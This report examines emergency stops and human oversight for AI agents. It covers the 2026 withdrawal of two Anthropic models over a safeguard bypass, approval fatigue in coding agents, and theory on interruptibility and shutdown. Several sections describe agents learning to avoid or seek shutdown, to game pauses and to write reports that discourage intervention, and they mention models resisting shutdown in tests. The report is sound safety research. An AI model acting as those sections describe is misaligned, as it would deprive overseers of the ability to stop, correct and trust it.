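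A system need not stay off until the investigation's final report is ready. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it required airlines to modify the battery system "before further flight". It took a similar approach with the 737 MAX, which it grounded for 20 months until November 2020. In both cases, operators had to make changes that removed the danger, but the regulator did not set a return date in advance or wait for the accident investigation to finish. For an AI system, this means finding enough of the cause to reproduce the fault, then showing that the repaired system no longer has it.

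The return itself should happen in stages. Suppose the payments agent's fault made one payment in four wrong. If the fault were still there, 11 correct payments in a row would happen by luck less than 5 per cent of the time. If it affected only one payment in 100, staff would need 299 correct payments for the same confidence. In general, the number needed is:

payments needed = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − share wrong)

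At 5 payments a minute, 299 payments take about an hour, and the company could have staff check each one before raising the speed. The test works only if the payments resemble those that caused trouble, so staff should first replay the original invoices without sending any money. Otherwise, a fault that appears only at the end of the month could go unnoticed.

People may still need the service while it is down. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. For the payments agent, that might mean staff paying wages and urgent invoices by hand. A backup agent that uses the same model is a poor fallback, since it may have the same fault or go offline at the same time.

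### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 tested most of these choices at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

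The order came three days later. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and did not demand a general shutdown. But the company couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other users. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

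The government cited national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. The bypass was a reasonable cause for concern because Anthropic had kept the less restricted version from the public. But the government did not publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

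Anthropic's weakest argument is that no harm had been proven, since an emergency stop is meant to prevent harm. Its argument about other models is stronger, because withdrawing one model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But outsiders could not judge whether other models offered the same help as this bypass without seeing the government's evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer.

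The restart was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July through Anthropic's API, Claude Code and other platforms the company controls. No law required any of these steps. Perez would require every emergency order to state its reasons, to expire after a short period unless the authority shows it is still necessary, and to specify the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the firm has met them.

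Those terms would also help customers plan. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 were without it for 19 days, and on the first day they had no date or list of conditions to help them estimate how long they would need a substitute.

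## Making sure people can and do use the override

Giving someone the authority to stop a system achieves nothing if they let it run, as escalator riders and airline pilots have done.

### Stops that people left unused

A man died after an escalator at Davis station in Somerville caught his shirt in February 2026, and no passer-by pressed the stop button. About a dozen people walked past him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, and roughly 18 minutes went by before one of them called 911. Perez notes that two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on. They seem to have realized that he needed help but not that the escalator needed to be stopped.

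WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that a rider has since used the button. On 31 July, someone hurt a hand when their clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, and the person ahead pressed stop. News of the February death may have taught people what the button is for. But the rider who pressed it in July was also on the escalator when the fall happened, while many of the people passing in February were on a staircase beside it.

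Even trained airline pilots rarely break off a landing when a written rule requires it. Airlines require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again, if the approach is "unstable", for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those cases.

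The project surveyed 2,340 pilots and found that they did not think the criteria were realistic. They had good reason, since crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and the Foundation's analysis found that its guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. If a rule requires people to stop too often, they learn to ignore it, even when stopping is necessary.

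### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

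Training does not seem to eliminate over-reliance on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half of them received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

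### Fading attention

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

A self-driving car that rarely makes a mistake puts its overseer in much the same position. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction, but also found that Uber had no adequate way of dealing with its operators' complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

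### Too little time to take over

A person who does notice a problem may not have time to deal with it. In automated driving, takeover time runs from the car's request for help until the driver takes control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster if they had practised or if the car alerted them with a sound or vibration.

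These averages are a poor basis for a safety limit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. At 65 mph, a car covers roughly 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 750 metres in 26. Drivers may also be holding the wheel before they are fully in control. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers could take 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

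Software agents can leave even less time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent typically worked for about 20 seconds between user messages. Users interrupted it in 4.5 per cent of these turns but objected to the result after 45.7 per cent of them, so most of the correction came after the agent had finished. Correcting the work afterwards is fine for draft code, which the programmer can discard, but too late for a payment.

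### Approval requests that nobody reads

An agent that asks before it acts gives its user as much time as they want to decide. But users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove people are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 people, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which software rather than the user checks each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

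Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This gap is serious because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

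In a survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. A survey can't establish the cause, but heavy users may simply hear about more incidents. Whatever the cause, warning people about the danger is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

User review fails partly because of the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

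*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. A person who gets five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth they are likely to approve even a malicious action. An agent that asks more often can therefore be less safe. One remedy is a sandbox, an environment where commands can't affect anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84 per cent. Automatic approval is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

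Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps one by one than new users do but interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. More worryingly, when businesses built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent in the most complex ones.

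An agent can help by stopping to ask when it is unsure, but the evidence conflicts on how often this happens. Anthropic reported that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their sample consists of programmers who chose to publish their sessions, so neither result is a safe guide to office work, and a rule shouldn't rely on the agent to ask.

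### Fear of blame

When someone stops a system unnecessarily, the disruption is obvious and they can be blamed for it, but nobody can point to the accident that a good stop prevented. Someone who worries about their job may reasonably let a system run despite having doubts about it. There is less evidence for this than for the other causes, but pressure at work clearly affects how people review. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

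Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every unstable approach that continues to a landing, without punishing the crew. Pilots then have to explain why they carried on, instead of why they stopped. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance. The project found managers generally disengaged from the problem, so they may need as much persuading as pilots.

The payments company could do something similar by budgeting for mistakes. A false pause costs it about €2,000, so it could set aside €20,000 a year to cover ten. The clerk who presses the button then doesn't have to defend the cost. A year without false pauses would be a reason to ask whether staff are too reluctant to press it.

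### Making people think first

Some interfaces make users think before they see a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. One group made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to click to see it, and a third had to wait for it. These designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

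Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a provider that competes on convenience has little reason to use them. A deployer also can't assume that these designs will help every overseer equally, because the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A newer idea is to have people set rules in advance, when they are not in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

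The rules made things worse, as people who set them blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with roughly 60 per cent for people who approved each action and 54 per cent for the automated reviewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already working. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

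Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The people who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved more of what they should have refused. Fewer prompts may let people pay more attention to each one, but people also need to recognise when an action goes beyond the task. For actions the agent should hardly ever need, a firm rule of "never", with exceptions that take some effort to make, is probably safer.

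Asking people to approve larger decisions may also help. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### Overriding a machine that is right

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people did better with an AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do best where the person was more accurate than the AI. Where the AI was more accurate, adding the person usually made the results worse, since someone who can't tell which answers are wrong will also reject some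 that are right.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment fits this pattern. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so letting either one block a command would have raised the total only to 943. If a person's approval could cancel a block, the 800 would have gone through.

An organisation therefore has to measure both the share of wrong outputs that the overseer lets through and the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. An overseer who rejects everything lets no wrong outputs through but is useless. Lowering one rate usually raises the other, in software as well as people. In Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode, a quick first check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases of an agent overstepping. Adding a more careful second check cut the wrong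 blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it rests on only 52 actions.

Suppose the payments company gives a reviewer 200 test payments, of which 40 are wrong. The reviewer misses 10 of the wrong payments (25 per cent) and rejects 16 of the 160 correct ones (10 per cent). A missed error costs €500, and rejecting a correct payment costs €10 in delay and staff time.

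| Wrong payments in normal work | Saved per 10,000 payments | Lost to wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €37,500 | €9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €3,750 | €9,990 |

The same reviewer is well worth having in the first case but costs more than they save in the second, even before counting their wages. As an agent gets more accurate, it makes sense to have people check only the payments most likely to be wrong or most expensive to get wrong.

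### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people for oversight they can't provide. The evidence suggests that reviewers often fail to catch an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes add their own. Worse, the requirement can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software with known faults and point to the reviewer as the safeguard, so nobody has to ask whether it should use the software.

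Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, it would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

One reply is that the problem is asking for "a human in the loop" without saying what the person is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles, such as correcting errors, stepping in during an emergency and taking responsibility. A loan officer may be unable to detect a subtle bias in a credit score, but can listen to an applicant and correct a wrong income figure. A rule should therefore name the errors the person is there to catch and the information that would reveal them.

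Another reply is to train and staff the role properly. Laws such as the EU's AI Act already require some of this, but the doctors in the 2025 trial had training and still followed bad advice, so a certificate is weak evidence that oversight will work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with trials in which overseers watch a system for a set time and researchers measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Such trials need expertise and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. But Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

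The machine can also stop itself and let a person decide whether it should continue. An inattentive overseer then causes a delay instead of an accident. Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective way to improve pilots' go-around decisions, although an alert still leaves the action to the crew. Auto mode goes further and blocks actions itself. It hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

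Automatic checks aren't always better than people. In Yan's study, people who approved each action did about as well as the automated reviewer, perhaps because they reviewed only 18 requests, which described everyday actions in plain language. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Green's objection is strongest where the reviewer has no independent way to check the output, as with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. It is weaker for the payments agent, because a clerk can compare a payment with an invoice. A company should not count an overseer as a safeguard unless it can say what that person would compare the output with.

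### Blame without control

An ineffective overseer can still be useful to a company as someone to blame. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

In the Uber crash, for example, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had chosen to have one person watch alone for hours, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

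Responsibility should depend on what each person could control. Before a company disciplines an overseer, it should establish whether they could see the fault, had enough time to act, had a working stop and could have used it without penalty. If the answer to any of these is no, the company should move on to investigating whoever designed the job. Otherwise, it has little reason to fix the design, and capable people will avoid the role.

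### Design rules

The table applies these findings to the payments team. The team's own figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Finding behind it | For the payments team |
|---|---|---|
| Let an automatic check stop clear dangers first | Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands and testers 13.6 per cent | The gateway pauses the agent before anyone has to notice a fault |
| Describe the effect of an action | Unclear prompts contributed to 31 reports of file damage | "Pay €48,000 to an account we have never used" |
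| Use "never" for actions the agent shouldn't need | Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", then approved the unwanted actions | The agent can't change its own payment limit |
| Limit how long one person reviews | Testers' catch rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent after 50 requests | A colleague takes over after 30 requests |
| Allow for slow responses | Takeovers without urgency took 2 to 26 seconds | The slowest drill sets the length of the hold |
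| Make the reviewer judge first when the stakes are high | Buçinca's designs reduced reliance on wrong advice | The clerk finds the supplier's bank details before seeing the agent's |
| Ask for reasons when someone carries on | Only 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around | Staff explain each alarm they dismiss, but not each pause |
| Measure both kinds of error | Combining people with a more accurate AI usually made results worse | Each month, reviewers get a mix of planted wrong and correct payments |

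Checking the planted payments takes up some of the attention that the other rules are meant to save, so the company should plant only a few and count them towards the limit of 30. If reviewers still miss most of the wrong payments, the company should stop relying on their approval and set the agent's hold and speed limit as if nobody were checking the payments.

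## Keeping a learning system from avoiding or seeking interruption

Fear of blame can make people reluctant to stop a system, and training can unintentionally lead the system itself to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A halted system usually receives no reward, so it can learn to avoid whatever leads people to halt it.

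Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If we ignore the time each job takes, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. It thereby avoids being shut down without tampering with its off switch.

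Something similar could happen to the payments agent if its provider trains it on records of past work and rewards each completed payment. Pauses lower the reward, so training favours behaviour that makes them rarer. The agent could learn to pay more accurately, or to make payments that are hard to check against purchase orders. If wrong payments lower the reward but pauses don't, the agent may instead learn to get itself paused whenever an invoice looks difficult.

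The provider can't solve this just by deleting the interrupted sessions. Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so is likely to introduce its own bias. The remaining records would contain only payments nobody stopped, which could make risky payments look safer than they are.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns. It should end up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again, however often people have stopped it before. The warehouse robot would go outside even though people would still shut it down when it rained.

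"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. When the stop signal arrives, a fixed "interruption policy", such as standing still, replaces the robot's learned behaviour. Whether the stop distorts the robot's learning depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate towards:

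reward + discount × value of the best next action

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the best next action even if the robot did something else. Suppose the robot steps outside and someone shuts it down. The best action outside was still to carry a box, worth 1, so if we ignore the discount, Q-learning values the step outside at about 1.

Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the robot actually took:

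reward + discount × value of the next action taken

If half the trips end in a forced shutdown worth 0, Sarsa's estimate for stepping outside falls towards 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

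Q-learning is protected only if the training program records the shutdown as a forced action. If it records only a trip that earned nothing, Q-learning will lower its estimate too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, cites an analysis that found the same split among agents whose actions someone else modifies. Some ignored the modifications, while others changed their behaviour to avoid those that reduced their reward.

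The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent, and that it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Most workplaces are much less forgiving than this. The proofs also show only what the robot learns in the long run, not how long it takes to learn it.

A more awkward condition is that the robot must sometimes ignore the stop. If people always stopped it in a certain situation, it might never learn what its other actions there were worth. In the proof, the robot therefore obeys with a probability that rises towards 1. In one schedule, the chance that it ignores a stop is c ÷ √n, where n is the number of times it has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the robot ignores one stop in 10 after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes ignored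 stops rarer but slows learning. This training should be done in a simulator, where an ignored stop can't hurt anyone.

Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. Their example of an open case is policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models works this way, so a provider can't simply cite the theorem. The result also doesn't cover scheduled stops, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m. A system should prepare for those, for example by finishing its current job, which it can't do if it acts as though no stop will come.

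### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that knows about its off switch would have a reason not to disable it. Their machine aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

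Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

A person who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the person errs with probability e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e

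Deferring is then better than acting only if e is below about 0.39. This limit is much lower when the machine is more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% of the time |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

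A machine that is certain about what its overseer wants gains nothing by deferring to them, even if they never make mistakes. If they might make mistakes, the machine has a reason to bypass them. Bypassing a person can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say that giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

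An overconfident machine may act when it should defer to its overseer. Suppose it puts the chance that an action is good at 99 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent, and its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. By its own estimate, the machine should act at once. But at the true probability, acting has an expected value of 2.5, compared with about 6.4 for deferring.

Real overseers also miss bad actions and block good ones at different rates. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. In this example, deferring to someone that inattentive would be worthwhile only if they blocked fewer than about 9 per cent of good actions.

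Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, but an under-confident one is ineffective. Their game also has no penalty for asking the human, whereas real overseers get worse at answering as requests pile up.

The game covers a single decision, and the machine can learn only from the person's response. If it could learn in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The machine also has less reason to defer to a person who seems error-prone. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no option to say that the two can't be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*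 that such forced choices can make a perfectly rational person look error-prone.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

A simpler approach would be to build a useful agent that has no preference about whether anyone switches it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest this is difficult. "Preference" here describes how an agent chooses and does not imply that it has feelings.

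**Preferences lead to interference.** An agent that prefers what happens if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the agent:

- has consistent preferences, which don't depend on what other options are available
- thinks at least one step ahead
- favours a better chance of whatever it prefers
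- treats gambles as equal if they differ only in the odds of outcomes it ranks equally
- has no objection to interfering with the button as such, and loses nothing by doing so.

**Useful agents have such preferences.** Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can run for a short or a long time, and either run can find between zero and five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, and can rank any two outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, one for each short run. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. It therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs.

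**Patient agents will make sacrifices to interfere with shutdown.** Thornley drops the assumption that interference requires no sacrifice. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. Under similar assumptions about its preferences, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding those 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more.

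Thornley doubts that training an agent not to interfere with interruptions would give much assurance, because developers could not tell whether it had learned to avoid interference in general or only the kinds they had penalised. They also could not tell whether it would still avoid interfering when it had an unusual amount to gain.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorems leave out the request to stop. A dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk may still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. In tests, some models have acted against shutdown, although Thorstad points out that the evidence is limited and that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour.

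Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The reply is less reassuring for the payments agent, because most alarms are false when faults are rare. An agent that had learned this would have little reason to treat a pause as evidence that it was doing harm.

Another approach is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid games to have preferences only between games of the same length. The agents collected close to the most coins possible for each length and showed little preference between longer and shorter games. Thorstad objects that such an agent can give up a great deal by not choosing to run longer. But this happens only if the agent can affect how long it runs, and in most workplaces the company should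 decide that anyway.

### Ranking the stop above every task

Benavoli and colleagues argue that obeying a stop must rank above every other goal, because no fixed reward for obedience is large enough. Suppose an agent values obeying a stop order at 1,000 and each completed payment at 1. With 500 payments left it will obey, but with 2,000 left it gains more by carrying on. An infinite reward doesn't work either. Infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

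One solution is to have the agent compare its options first by whether they comply with the current instruction, and consider the value of the work only to break a tie. After a stop order, the agent then prefers stopping with nothing done to finishing a million payments. Without a stop order, it prefers carrying on to stopping, so it does not seek shutdown either.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value, that it knows which instruction is in force, and that its preferences about stopping are independent of its preferences about the task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, so the proof does not rule out an agent that prepares early to interfere with a later order. A strict ranking could also make an agent useless if it were unsure whether an order had arrived, because it would put even a tiny gain in certainty ahead of any amount of work. Benavoli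 and colleagues say a rule such as "do not kill" carries this danger, since it might forbid driving, but they think a stop instruction is clear enough to avoid most of it.

Putting obedience first is safe only if stopping the system is safe, so Benavoli and colleagues also call for a fallback, such as a pilot who can take over from an autopilot.

This ranking is also hard to teach by example. If the training examples don't record whether the person wanted the system off, the system will learn whichever preference was more common and apply it every time. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build the ranking in, but they don't say how. This is a serious gap for language models, whose priorities come largely from training.

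### A system whose main goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the stranger idea of making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The system can't easily reach its off switch, so it normally does the work.

Conitzer describes a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as strong as possible. The off switch lies just outside the inner sandbox, and any ability that would make the system dangerous should also let it escape that sandbox. If the worry is unrestricted web access, for example, visiting one particular website could shut the system down. A system that became too capable would then switch itself off.

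Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system this way, based on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system escapes and switches itself off at once.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

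Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last may be the hardest to rely on, because developers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. Customers might also have come to depend on the system by the time it reaches the switch.

The proposal is about advanced AI and fits badly with an ordinary stop rule. The gateway pauses the payments agent after five mismatched payments and shuts it down if the problem continues. An agent whose main goal was to be off would have a reason to make wrong payments. Conitzer recognises that a system might choose a harmful route to shutdown, and would try to make the harmless route the easiest. A company that stops its agent when it makes mistakes has instead made the harmful route the easiest.

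### A stop that needs no cooperation

These approaches all rely on internal features of the system, such as how it learns, how confident it is or how it ranks its goals. An inspector can't easily check these features, and an update can change them. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to stopping but have no robust solution. A required stop should therefore work even if the system resists it.

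Thornley's theorems also suggest why this helps. They concern agents that can change the chance that someone presses the button. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can't do that, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An office agent may well have information about its own off switch, but its preferences matter much less if the controls sit outside it, as with the payments gateway. The Singapore Consensus's definition of interruptibility requires that an agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it.

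The agent can still influence the people who decide whether to stop it. If staff judge it by its own reports, and training has rewarded it for avoiding pauses, it may write reports that give them no reason to intervene. This is another reason to rely on records that the agent can't edit.

A rule should also require providers to tell customers whether they train on interrupted sessions and how they score the interruptions. If pauses counted against the payments agent in training, the company should check whether the agent has started to favour the kinds of payment that the gateway checks badly.

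## Testing whether the stop works

A stop that the agent can't tamper with can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong setting or a broken connection. The automatic stop did nothing when an OpenAI agent got online during a training run. A broken stop usually looks the same as a working one until someone needs it. Engineers who design shutdown systems for plants and railways have long had this problem, and they have a method for estimating how often a stop will fail and for finding faults before the stop is needed.

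### The four safety integrity levels

The method is called functional safety, and its main measure is the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a safety device does not work when it is called on. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides the measure into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these ranges:

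| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails less than once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

The level a device needs depends on the danger. Suppose a reactor's pressure gets dangerously high once in 10 years, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown must then fail no more than once in 500 demands, which is level 2.

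These ranges apply to devices that people expect to need at most once a year. Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that the standard counts dangerous failures per hour for devices used more often. A gateway that slows an agent several times a day belongs in this group.

### How often to test

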